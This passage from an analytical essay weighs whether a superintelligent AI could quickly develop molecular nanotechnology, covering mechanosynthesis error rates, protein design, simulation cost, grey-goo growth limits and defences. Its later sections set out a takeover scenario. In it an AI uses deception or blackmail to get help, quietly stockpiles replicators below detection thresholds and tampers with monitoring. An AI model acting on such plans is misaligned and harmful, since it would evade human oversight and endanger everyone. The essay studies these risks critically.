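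The product is also not diamond, in which each carbon atom has four neighbours rather than the two it has in these chains. The chains are single strands with both ends fixed to the silicon, far from a solid three-dimensional part. The difficulty of seeing a diamond surface, which stopped Moriarty's group, also remains, because CBN chose a silicon surface that microscopists have studied for decades.

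The microscope performs one operation at a time. Drexler's minimal assembler has about 20 million atoms, so building something that size with a tool that places two atoms per operation would take about 10 million operations. At one operation a minute, which is optimistic because every small advance needs a new image, this would take 19 years. It would also use up 10 million tools. The tools are made by chemical synthesis and the probes are etched from silicon wafers. Nothing in this process could grow exponentially, because the apparatus makes none of its own parts.

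### The arithmetic of errors

Reliability is the easiest gap to measure. If each step works 93 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the product, the chance that every step has worked falls below one half at the tenth step and to about 0.07 per cent (0.93¹⁰⁰) at the hundredth. A 100-step product would therefore take about 1,400 attempts, on average, to make successfully once.

| Success rate per step | Chance that 100 steps all work | Steps with an even chance of no mistake |
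|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.07% | between 9 and 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 |
| 99.99993% | 99.99% | about 1 million |

To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, the error rate per step has to be about 7 in 10 million (ln 2 divided by a million). That is 100,000 times lower than the present rate of 7 in 100.

These figures assume that no errors are corrected, but the inverted microscope makes correction possible by letting the operator look at the site after every step. Suppose that the operator repairs a fraction r of all failures, restoring the site to its earlier state and trying again. The chance that a step eventually works is then 0.93 / (1 − 0.07r). If nine failures in ten are repairable, this chance is 99.25 per cent, and all 100 steps succeed 47 per cent of the time. If 99 in 100 are repairable, all 100 steps succeed 93 per cent of the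 time. Each attempt would be no more reliable than before, and the extra attempts would add only about 8 per cent to the work.

Completing a million steps would still be very difficult. At the present failure rate, it would take about 75,000 repairs, and no more than about one in 100,000 could go wrong for an even chance of success. Both the tools and the repair process would have to improve. If steps failed once in 1,000 attempts, a repair process that missed one failure in 1,400 would be good enough for the same chance.

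Some of the necessary repairs look feasible. If a tool removes a hydrogen atom by mistake, the operator could put one back. In 2017 a Canadian group that included Taleana Huff, later of CBN, used a microscope tip to bond single hydrogen atoms to silicon. But the CBN papers describe no tool for removing carbon that has bonded in the wrong place. A builder could instead make small parts, throw away the bad ones and join the good ones together, much as Drexler's factory would discard faulty blocks. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a ten-step part comes out right slightly less than half the time, so each good part would take about two attempts. But nobody has shown how to detach the parts from the silicon and join them. The microscope also images only the top of the workpiece, so in a solid part the operator would have to catch each mistake before the next layer of atoms covered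 it.

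## Whether a superhuman system could invent nanotechnology quickly

Even if physics permits a nanofactory, developing one might take a century, which would give people plenty of time to notice. Premise 3 requires an AI to develop one quickly with existing tools. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that a week might be enough. The best laboratory today places two carbon atoms at a time and fails in about 7% of attempts, so the AI would have to invent nearly everything else in that week.

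### The week in outline

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI learns to predict protein folding well enough to design chains of amino acids that fold into working parts. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories, which make such molecules to order, and uses payment, deception or blackmail to get someone to combine the molecules when they arrive. The parts form a crude machine that works in water and, like a ribosome, follows instructions from outside. The AI uses this machine to build a better one, and repeats the process until it reaches molecular nanotechnology.

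The week starts only when the AI can solve the folding problem. Yudkowsky wrote that the remaining steps would "imaginably" take about that long, and noted that some laboratories boasted of delivery within 72 hours. At that speed, only two orders placed one after the other could arrive in a week. The AI could use the first delivery to correct its mistakes in the second order, but then the machine would have to work. Delivery times would matter much less after that, because the machine could make parts for its successors. The scenario therefore assumes that the AI can get an entirely new kind of machine right by thinking, in one or two attempts.

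### What AI can do with proteins

The folding step has largely come true. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) treats this as the solution to the long-standing protein-folding problem. AlphaFold doesn't predict how the chain reaches its finished shape, and it does less well with floppy proteins, but a designer mostly cares about the finished shape.

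AlphaFold's success is good evidence that an AI can find shortcuts. Computer scientists had shown that idealised versions of the folding problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Simulating the atoms directly would take about a trillion steps for a protein that folds in a millisecond. AlphaFold avoided both difficulties by finding regularities in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had measured since the 1970s. The shortcut therefore depended on decades of laboratory work, and chemists have no comparable archive of the reactions a nanofactory would use.

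The AI in the scenario must also work in the other direction, starting from a function and finding a protein that performs it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that bind to a chosen target protein. The models ran specialist design programs already used in the field, in sessions of one or two days with almost no human help. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 of the designs. Of these, 354 (27 per cent) bound their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent, according to Anthropic. The models produced at least one successful design for 14 of the 15 targets.

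The results were uneven. None of 90 designs clearly bound one of the targets, a large, flexible bacterial protein with a smooth surface. On another target, the weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic does not know why. Most of the targets were also standard ones that researchers have studied for years.

Suppose that the crude machine in Yudkowsky's scenario needed ten different parts, each as hard to design as a minibinder, and that the AI ordered as many designs for each as Anthropic did. If each part had a 14 in 15 chance of getting at least one working design, there would be about a 50% chance that all ten did, which would be impressive for a first attempt. But somebody would have to test the designs before combining the ones that worked, and that would use up one of the two deliveries. The parts of a machine also have to move, speed up reactions and fit their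 neighbours, whereas a minibinder only has to stick to something.

The mail-order step has become easier in one way. AI agents can send protein sequences directly to an automated laboratory run by Adaptyv, one of the two testing companies, so an AI would not need to trick anyone into handling vials to get a standard test. It would probably have to wait longer than 72 hours, though, since Anthropic writes that laboratory validation still takes weeks.

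### From soft parts to stiff ones

Nobody has shown a protein system that builds stiff, non-biological machinery, but researchers have made some of the parts such a system might use. In 2022, for example, Alexis Courbet and colleagues at the University of Washington designed protein rings and axles that fitted together. In their images, the rings appeared to sit at several angles around the axle, presumably because random thermal motion turned them. The device had no motor and did no work.

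In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain how they think an AI could get further. Ribosomes can make only proteins, but proteins help to make other materials, such as bone and wood. Designed proteins might therefore make small tools out of something stronger than protein, and those tools might make better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution did not take this path because a half-built arm for positioning atoms is no use to an organism.

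Bone and wood show that soft machinery can produce hard materials, but neither material is atomically precise. Plant enzymes make lignin, which stiffens wood, by producing reactive molecules that then link up largely at random. The mineral in bone grows as small crystals among protein fibres. A nanofactory needs parts that are both strong and atomically precise, so these examples do not show how to get from soft machines to hard ones, which is the step Jones worries about.

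*For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post, compares building molecular nanotechnology to making arbitrary Lego structures by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares use almost the same comparison for ordinary chemistry, and say that mechanosynthesis would be like being able to pick up single bricks and put them where you want. Both comparisons are fair, but they describe different stages. A finished nanofactory could place individual molecules, whereas the AI in the scenario would first have to use ordinary chemistry to build tools that can do so.

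### Instructions from a loudspeaker

Yudkowsky suggested that the crude machine might take its instructions from patterns of sound, played through a speaker attached to the beaker. In the discussion under *For FAI*, a critic objected that sound waves are far too long for this. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so at 20 kilohertz, roughly the top of human hearing, its wavelength is

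1,500 / 20,000 = 0.075 metres, or 7.5 centimetres

A wave that long presses almost equally on every machine in a small beaker, so it cannot be used to target one machine by its position. Higher frequencies don't solve this, because a wavelength of 100 nanometres would require 15 gigahertz, and water absorbs sound of that frequency within about a micrometre.

The reply is that the AI could send the same timed signal to trillions of identical machines, which would carry out the same steps together, so it would not need to pick out single machines. A small receiver can detect a long wave, just as a microphone a few millimetres wide can pick up a bass note several metres long. The data rate would also be high enough. If the speaker sent 20,000 bits a second, a million 10-bit instructions would take about eight minutes.

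A protein would still have to detect the sound above thermal noise. A pressure change ΔP that squeezes a sensor by a volume ΔV delivers an energy of ΔP × ΔV. To deliver ten times the thermal energy kT at a pressure of 10,000 pascals, which is loud but feasible, the sensor's volume would have to change by about 4,100 cubic nanometres. A cube of that volume would be 16 nanometres across, many times larger than a typical protein. But some bacteria make hollow, gas-filled protein shells big enough to respond to sound, and researchers already use them in ultrasound imaging. Controlling protein machines with a loudspeaker therefore looks possible in principle, although nobody has built one that takes instructions this way. The wavelength objection rules out only the version of the idea in which each machine gets its own instructions.

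### Why accurate simulation is expensive

Some people who expect fast progress doubt that a superintelligence would need chemistry experiments. Physicists have known the basic equation for electrons in molecules since 1926, and on this view an experiment is just a convenient way to avoid a very long calculation.

The calculation is long because every electron repels every other, so nobody can work out their behaviour one electron at a time. An exact calculation has to include all the ways of arranging the electrons together, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the system. Chemists therefore use approximations. One of the most trusted, CCSD(T), needs computation that grows as the seventh power of system size, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computation by 128. Density functional theory (DFT), a popular method that needs less computation, works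 mainly from the density of the electrons, and its computation typically grows as the third power.

More computing buys surprisingly little with the accurate methods:

| How the cost grows with size n | What a million times more computing buys |
|---|---|
| n³ (typical DFT) | 100 times as many atoms |
| n⁴ | 32 times as many atoms |
| n⁷ (CCSD(T)) | about 7 times as many atoms |
| 2ⁿ (roughly, an exact answer) | 20 more places for electrons to be |

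The computing needed for CCSD(T) grows as the seventh power of the number of atoms, so a million times more computing would let it handle about 7.2 times as many. If a research group can handle 30 atoms today, it could then handle about 215. That is far too few to model a factory, but roughly enough for one molecular tool and the patch of surface it touches. For checking single reactions, a bigger worry than the scaling is that CCSD(T) can be wrong when bonds are half broken, which is the moment that matters in mechanosynthesis.

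The head of a company trying to develop MNT argued in an online debate that developing it requires experiments. He said that calculations that use little computing power often have errors larger than the energy differences that decide a reaction, and that they fail to predict how atoms rearrange on the surfaces of silicon, gold and other materials. He added that some of the reaction sequences Freitas and Merkle had calculated proved wrong in the laboratory. He concluded that MNT would take years of laboratory work, whether a person or a machine did it.

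He overstated parts of this. He claimed that helium was the largest thing an accurate method could simulate, but chemists use one such method, CCSD(T), on molecules with dozens of atoms. DFT also correctly predicts that atoms pair up on the silicon surface used in CBN's carbon experiments. His concern about small energy differences is harder to dismiss. In those experiments, the bond that had to break and the bond that had to hold differed in calculated strength by only 0.06 electronvolts. Common forms of DFT can misjudge the barrier to a reaction by 0.2 electronvolts or more, and an error of 0.2 electronvolts changes the predicted rate at room temperature about 2,000-fold.

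### Ways around the cost

An AI might learn a shortcut for chemistry, as AlphaFold did for proteins. In 2025 Meta and its collaborators released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million DFT calculations for training models to predict the same results much faster. Such models make large simulations practical, but they reproduce the errors of DFT. To reduce those errors, Microsoft researchers developed Skala, a version of DFT released the same year that includes a component learned from highly accurate calculations. Its predictions of the energy needed to pull small molecules apart were accurate to within about 0.04 electronvolts, and it used roughly as much computation as ordinary DFT.

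These results weaken the claim that accurate chemical calculations will always take too much computation. But a learned method is most reliable on cases like those it was trained on, and stretched bonds between a tool and a crowded surface are not much like small molecules at rest. Without measurements, the AI could not be sure how far to trust the method. Published measurements would help, but some are wrong and the AI would have to guess which.

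The AI could also choose designs that are easy to predict. Drexler required an energy difference of about 0.9 electronvolts for a tool to release its atoms reliably, which gives one failure in 10¹⁵. If the true difference were 0.2 electronvolts smaller than calculated, the tool would still fail only about once in 600 billion operations. An AI that accepted only reactions with such large margins could manage with fairly crude chemical calculations. Moving parts are even easier to predict. The company head agreed that if parts are stiff and slow enough, they can be described by mechanical models that need much less computation.

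Defenders of the fast scenario add that engineers build so many prototypes because people think slowly and their time is expensive. A mind that could think for centuries about each prototype might calculate far more and leave larger margins wherever it was unsure. This would catch many mistakes, but not those caused by a reaction the AI never thought to calculate. It would also work only if there are enough reactions with large margins to build every part of a factory.

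In the same debate, another participant asked whether 10,000 of the smartest scientists could design MNT if they had perfect memories and a billion years to think, but limited computing and effectively no experiments. He guessed they had perhaps a 40 per cent chance. The company head answered "absolutely not" and compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back, which no amount of thinking can reveal.

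The comparison fits chemistry poorly, because known equations determine how a given set of atoms will react, while no such equations determine the number of fingers. It works better for facts about particular things, such as the defects on a real surface or the impurities in a delivered vial. Yudkowsky's AI would have to learn these facts by observation or find a design that works regardless of them.

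### Faster laboratories

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow a superintelligence down. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they compare this to a shopping trip, where a faster car doesn't shorten the hour spent in the shop. But they think a superintelligence would also reduce the time spent on experiments, by learning more from each one and running many quicker ones at once.

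In a separate test, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check the identity and purity of a compound. Claude analyzed the files from one in 23 minutes and the other in 19, and its results agreed closely with the laboratory's. The instruments need only minutes per sample, but the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement. Nearly all of that delay came from people processing samples one at a time, and an AI could remove most of it.

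Other delays are physical. The biologist Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that experiments fail and need repeating, reagents and specialised instruments take time to arrive, and shared facilities have waiting lists. He adds that approvals for work with people, animals or dangerous organisms take months. An AI that ignored the rules could skip the approvals, but it would still need the instruments.

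Automated laboratories help most with standard tests. Adaptyv's machines can test many proteins at once because the steps are nearly the same for each. But CBN places carbon atoms one operation at a time. Before CBN published its results, the company head asked which laboratory an AI could possibly email for the data it needed. There is now at least one, but it cannot run thousands of such experiments in parallel.

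An experiment that depends on an earlier result also has to wait for that result, however many other experiments run in parallel. A thousand microscopes could test a thousand tools in a day, but they could not test a second-generation tool before anyone knew which first-generation tool worked. The whole project therefore takes at least the number of rounds that must happen in sequence multiplied by the time each round takes.

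| Rounds in sequence | 3 hours each | 3 days each | 3 weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 hours | 6 days | 6 weeks |
| 50 | 6 days | 5 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 4 months | 8 years | 58 years |

Yudkowsky's week corresponds to two rounds of three days each. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still take as long as the table shows. It could finish sooner only by needing fewer rounds or making each round shorter.

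### The disputed enzyme

A controversy in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to separate an AI's contribution from the laboratory work behind it. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. Anthropic said this would have taken an expert weeks or months.

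One agent noticed a row of short, repeating DNA sequences next to the gene for one of the enzymes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. Human scientists then did all the laboratory experiments. Anthropic's early results suggested that the system might be programmable, but its function remained unknown. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

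Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is named as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His team linked them to the repeating sequences more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The findings were unpublished, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude while using it for writing and other tasks. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those drafts.

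Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. It also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed to have discovered only its link with the repeating sequences. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre accepted that the overlap might be a coincidence, though it struck him, partly because both teams had used the same data from a 2022 experiment. Outsiders could learn more by examining the agents' logs, or by repeating the search with a model Anthropic trained before Mestre shared his findings.

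If Anthropic is right, its agents took 21 hours to find a pattern that had taken a specialist up to three years alongside his other work. This would be strong evidence that AI can speed up the search for ideas. But the agents relied on DNA people had collected from oceans and soil, earlier research into the enzyme family, and measurements from the 2022 experiment. Weeks after the announcement, nobody had still established what the system does. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, even the central idea may have come from unpublished human research.

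Either way, the case only partly supports a fast route to MNT. Biology has enormous databases in which a tireless reader can find things that people have missed, but the public record of controlled mechanosynthesis with carbon consists of a few hundred attempts by one company, most of which repeated the same few steps.

### From weeks to decades

People who disagree about the timetable may be imagining different AIs. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that forecasters first define a particular technology, then specify the AI, and only then estimate how long development would take. Specifying the AI includes stating how many copies run, how fast they think and what equipment they control. Estimates for MNT have rarely followed this method, but each implies that the AI would need a certain number of rounds of experiments.

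An AI could develop nanotechnology in a week or a few weeks only if it needed almost no rounds of experiment. It would have to settle nearly every design choice by calculation, and the route through proteins would have to work on the first or second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares now give a less precise estimate than Yudkowsky did in 2008. They write that developing such technology "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", and that they do not expect the testing phase to be very long. They call this their best guess. They also suggest that superintelligences could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At 10,000 times human speed, a week would allow about 190 years' worth of human thought.

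MNT could arrive within months even if the AI needed many rounds, provided each took only hours. Rounds that short might be possible if the AI controlled automated laboratories built for the purpose, or if its first crude machines could test their own successors. Existing automated laboratories test proteins in bulk, so the AI would probably have to design and build the equipment first, which would add to the total time.

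An estimate of years assumes that the AI designs better experiments than people do but still has to learn from surprises, which is the company head's view. Another critic in the online debates expected the AI to gather many microscopes and vacuum chambers, test many ways of forming bonds, improve its simulations with the results and only then attempt a factory. The estimate also depends on how much AI speeds up research. titotal guessed that MNT was at least 60 years away at the current pace. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it might, those 60 years would become six. The evidence to date fits this range best, because AI has greatly shortened design and analysis, while even well-understood protein tests still take weeks.

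Those who expect MNT to take decades, or doubt that it will ever arrive, assume that intelligence is not the main thing missing. Jones's objections support this assumption. If no workable series of machines leads from soft parts in water to stiff parts in a vacuum, a better designer will only find out sooner that the routes fail. Some sceptics also argue that humans and machines both need practice to become good at a task, and that the data for practising mechanosynthesis do not exist yet. An AI that was superhuman at programming could then start out as a beginner at mechanosynthesis, and would learn only as fast as experiments under a microscope could be done.

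## How fast replicating machines could spread and whether they could be stopped

According to premise 4, people could not stop or correct the AI in time. How much time they would have depends partly on how fast the AI's machines multiply. Suppose the problems in the last three sections can be solved and self-copying molecular machines exist.

### Thirty-three hours on paper

One machine weighing a picogram (a trillionth of a gram), about as much as a bacterium, would take 33 hours to outweigh the carbon in all living things if it and all its descendants copied themselves every 20 minutes. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses a figure of about 550 billion tonnes for that carbon. This is 5.5 × 10²⁹ times the mass of the first machine, or slightly less than 2⁹⁹, so the machines would reach it in 99 doublings.

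Nearly all of the growth would come at the end. After 22 hours the machines would weigh about 74 tonnes, and with 3 hours and 20 minutes to go they would have only a thousandth of their final mass.

*E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can also divide every 20 minutes in a laboratory, but it has never come close to consuming the biosphere because it runs out of food first. A litre of rich broth supports about a trillion bacteria. A single cell dividing every 20 minutes would produce that many in about 13 hours, and the next doubling would need a second litre. Plants hold about 450 billion of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, and much of that is in wood, which *E. coli* cannot digest.

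Energy would run short too. The last of the 99 doublings would add 275 billion tonnes of carbon in 20 minutes. Living things use about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon, according to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). At that rate, the last doubling would need about 50 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Bacteria that ate other organisms would not need the sunlight, but they would have to get rid of a lot of heat.

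Transport is another limit on growth. Bacteria in the middle of a colony depend on food that seeps in from the edge, and once the middle starves, only the rim grows. The colony then widens by a fixed amount each hour instead of doubling. Competitors, predators and viruses also limit bacterial growth.

Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, estimated how often bacteria divide in nature by comparing the mutations they accumulate in a year with the number they acquire per division. They estimated that *E. coli* divides about once every 15 hours, with a wide margin of error, and that the median for all bacteria is about 7 hours. Bacteria also die about as fast as they divide. Slow division alone could not protect the rest of the biosphere, because even at 15 hours each, 99 doublings would take only 62 days.

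Some sceptics take all this as evidence that nanotechnology could do no worse. In the discussion under *For FAI*, one quotes a physics professor: "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." Others reply that a designed machine need not share the limits of living things, since jets outperform birds partly by burning fuel that birds can't use.

Both sides have a point, because bacteria are good evidence about the physical limits on replicating machines but weak evidence about the biological ones. Like a bacterium, a designed machine would need energy, have to move materials and give off heat. Rock would be poor food for either, since most of it has already reacted with oxygen and holds little usable energy. But a machine might be able to digest wood, and no virus or predator would be adapted to attack it.

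### Freitas's heat limit

Freitas calculated the physical limits on "ecophagy", his term for machines feeding on living things. He chose living things because they supply both carbon and energy. The smallest machine he thought could do this has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in about 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them, its descendants could consume the biosphere in just over two hours.

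Replicating machines that drifted on the wind from a single site would take about a month to spread around the world, but from a million evenly spaced sites they would take only about 40 minutes. A shortage of some elements might also slow them. Existing designs for molecular machines contain, by weight, up to 41 times as much sulphur as the human body, so machines that fed on living things might copy themselves 41 times more slowly. An attacker could avoid the delay by scattering the machines in advance, and the shortage by using a design that needs less sulphur.

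Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that simple methods of molecular manufacturing would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product. A machine that builds its own mass in 100 seconds would then produce a megawatt per kilogram. Slower machines would be cooler but would take longer to multiply:

| Time to make a copy | Heat given off per kilogram | Time for 99 doublings |
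|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 million watts | under 3 hours |
| 20 minutes | 83,000 watts | 33 hours |
| 1 day | 1,200 watts | 99 days |
| 100 days | 12 watts | 27 years |

A tonne of the fastest machines would give off as much heat as a large power station produces in electricity, and infrared satellites could detect that heat. The slowest machines would be hard to detect from space, but they would take decades to spread.

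Heat also limits how fast the machines could work across the whole planet. The Earth can lose more heat only by becoming warmer, so faster machines would make it hotter, and above 100 °C the biomass they feed on would boil. Freitas calculated that machines that warmed the surface by about 4 °C, roughly what climate monitoring could detect at once, would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. If they warmed the surface to 27 °C, about 19 °C above the starting point in his simplified model, the phase in which heat slows them down would last about seven months.

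### How much the 20 months depend on efficiency

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised Freitas's numbers but not his conclusion. He noted that stealthy machines would presumably be designed to waste little energy, and that at 100 megajoules per kilogram they would be less efficient than plants. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months shrink to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram was possible in theory, and by Freitas's figures the last doubling could then take about 17 minutes without the heat boiling anything. Freitas had already argued that no known design comes close to such efficiency, and that machines able to digest every kind of organism would probably be inefficient.

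The 20 months are also too long on Freitas's own assumptions. He applied Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram to living matter, but the estimate is for finished machines. By Freitas's figures, living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines, and building them would release about 1.2 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4 °C warmer could shed about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun, so the process could finish in about four and a half months. The newer estimate of living carbon is half as large as his, which would halve the time, and a more realistic figure for how well the Earth radiates heat would then add about 40 per cent, giving roughly three months.

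This would still be far longer than 33 hours, so heat does rule out simple doubling for wasteful machines. Finney's other objection is more damaging. Freitas treated early detection as most of the solution, but somebody also has to stop the machines. Finney noted that people would notice the loss of New York well before they saw any sign of the machines in climate data.

### Dust, seabed and rock

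Freitas also considered machines that multiply somewhere else first and attack living things later, or that harm them indirectly.

"Grey dust" would float in the air, copy itself from carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen, and run on sunlight. Particles of the most efficient version would be about half a micrometre across and copy themselves in about 46 minutes. If it spread instantly, the dust could block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after two days. Only about three and a half hours would pass between a dimming that instruments of the time could detect and complete coverage.

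As a remedy, he proposed a fleet of machines that carry very fine nets and cannot copy themselves. With 88 kilograms of them at each of a million sites, about one per town, the fleet could sweep the whole atmosphere in 24 hours. Better dust monitors might also raise the alarm much earlier than the dimming would. But the 88,000 tonnes of advanced nanomachines would have to be in place before the attack, because nobody could build them in three and a half hours.

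On the seabed, machines could use carbon from deposits of frozen methane, which hold more than ten times as much carbon as living things. Freitas estimated that instruments could detect the machines' heat once about 20,000 tonnes of them were operating worldwide, which is less than a billionth of the mass of the available carbon. The estimate assumes that somebody is measuring the temperature of the whole seabed closely enough. On bare rock, machines made of silicon and aluminium would depend on sunlight and would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of living things.

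Freitas recommended constant infrared surveillance by satellite, a research programme on defences and a moratorium on building "artificial life", by which he meant machines that forage and copy themselves. He exempted computer simulations and biological experiments.

### Why a factory has no need to run wild

In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that no manufacturer would have a reason to build a machine that can sustain itself outdoors, because a fixed factory can make products more simply and efficiently than free-living replicators can. A fixed factory can also make more factories, so production still grows exponentially, but the growth stops if people stop supplying the factories with power, purified chemicals and instructions.

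A machine that forages has to find food, digest whatever it finds, move around and survive the weather without help. None of these abilities would improve the products it makes. Phoenix therefore thought runaway replication could come only from a deliberate and difficult engineering project. Engineers could also guard against accidental mutation, for example by encrypting a machine's instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles them all.

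In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that if he could start again, he would choose a less catchy term than "grey goo" and describe desktop factories sooner. People might then have pictured a bulky box with a fan and small rubber feet. He had included the grey goo scenario in *Engines of Creation* so that readers would see the dangers of nanotechnology as well as its benefits, but it drew attention away from what he considered the chief danger, that competing states and companies would deliberately use powerful technology.

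This argument suggests that an accident is unlikely, but it is about manufacturers' incentives. An AI that wanted to do without people would have a use for machines that need no outside supplies. The safety of Drexler's safer design, the fixed factory, also depends on who controls the supply. An AI that controlled such a factory might get what it wanted by making large numbers of machines that never copy themselves.

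### Quiet growth

An accidental replicator would grow as fast as it could wherever it happened to be, and somebody would probably notice the heat or the damage. But an AI could plan to avoid detection. Freitas described a two-phase strategy that human attackers could use to do this. The machines first multiply slowly and discreetly, then stop copying themselves and attack together.

Machines replicating in secret would still need energy and materials, but the amounts depend on their purpose. They could not consume the biosphere unnoticed, but they could discreetly build a stock of 1,000 tonnes, even if each kilogram took 100 megajoules. Over a month, this would give off about 39 megawatts of heat in total, around 50,000 times less than Freitas thought instruments could detect on the seabed. Less than half a square kilometre of average land vegetation contains enough carbon for the whole stock.

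Nobody knows whether 1,000 tonnes of machines, about an eighth of a gram per person, would be enough to defeat humanity. Freitas calculated that about 40 grams inside a human body could destroy enough tissue to kill within a second, but that a milligram would take about 60 years. These figures cover only machines that drill through tissue, and an AI might disable power grids or defences instead.

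An AI could also plan around the defences. Freitas's detection thresholds are public, so whoever designs the replicators, human or AI, could aim to keep them at half of each threshold. The AI could tamper with the monitoring systems, or build up its stock where the extra heat would be harder to notice, such as near factories or hot springs. An accidental release would involve no such planning, so calculations of how quickly people would discover one are of little use for predicting how quickly they would discover a deliberate attack.

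### Machines that have never been outdoors

One reply is that the machines would have to work the first time in places where nobody had tested them. Freitas thought that machines able to eat the biosphere could come only from a long and deliberate effort. He mentions that researchers who injected pollution-eating bacteria underground had trouble getting them to move through the groundwater, because the negatively charged cells stuck to positively charged iron oxides in the soil. Molecular machines would run into many unforeseen problems like this in soil, seawater and living tissue.

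An AI could test its machines outdoors, but each test would take time and might expose the AI. If the chance of discovery were 20 per cent a year, a three-year programme would have only about a 50 per cent chance of staying secret. The AI could reduce the risk by testing in sealed containers filled with samples from outside, or by starting from organisms that already survive outdoors. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that combinations of living organisms and larger machines could spread almost as fast as grey goo, though the essay also assumes that the AI can be confident in its designs. How much field testing a superintelligence would need is the same question as how many rounds of laboratory experiments it would need, and calculations about heat or carbon cannot answer it.

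### Defenders with machines of their own

Freitas expected the defence to have three advantages. It could build its machines in advance, they would not have to copy themselves while fighting, and destroying a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one. He also gave a condition for holding an attack steady:

mass of defending machines ≥ (time to disable one attacker ÷ time for an attacker to copy itself) × mass of attacking machines

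If a defender needs 10 seconds to find and disable an attacker that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, one tonne of defenders can contain 100 tonnes of attackers. But if the attackers are well hidden and finding each one takes 10,000 seconds, the defenders must outweigh them ten to one. Once the attackers stop copying themselves and start attacking, Freitas thought only the advantage of preparation would remain fully effective.

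Freitas's most ambitious proposal was a worldwide immune system. About 10²¹ tiny machines would visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, using 10 gigawatts of power. They could find a milligram of hostile machines in a redwood tree in about a tenth of a second. Finney objected that the system would be among the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable, while Freitas assumed attackers less efficient than green plants. He wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone had built the system.

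Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that a shield might itself attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. Freitas and Merkle still thought effective countermeasures were feasible, though they expected them to take significant effort. They also thought attempts to ban research would mainly slow the responsible groups who might develop a defence.

All three of Freitas's advantages assume the two sides have equivalent technology. In Yudkowsky's scenario they do not, because the AI invents molecular nanotechnology before anyone else knows it exists. Even a short delay could then be decisive. If both sides start with the same mass and double every 20 minutes, a defence that begins 3 hours and 20 minutes late has about a thousandth as many machines as the attacker. If it begins a day late, the attacker has about 5 × 10²¹ times as many machines.

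People might have other AIs on their side, which could watch for unusual orders and unexplained heat, or develop the same technology. These AIs would have to know what to look for, but they would not have to match the attacker in every respect if they could find it during the quiet phase, when it has few machines and has to avoid attention.

Measuring how much energy a real replicator used per kilogram and how long it took to make a copy would let engineers calculate how fast it could spread and how much heat it would give off. That could settle part of this dispute, but it would not show whether the defenders' AIs would be months or years behind the attacker, or whether they would side with people. Those questions depend on the first-mover effect and on premise 2. If several AIs of similar ability existed and most were trustworthy, a secret build-up would be very risky for any one of them.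 An AI with a long lead and no capable rival could safely wait until its machines were ready.

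## Whether the argument needs nanotechnology

If MNT turned out to be impossible, premise 3 would lose its best-known example. How much that would weaken the argument depends on the purpose the example serves in it.

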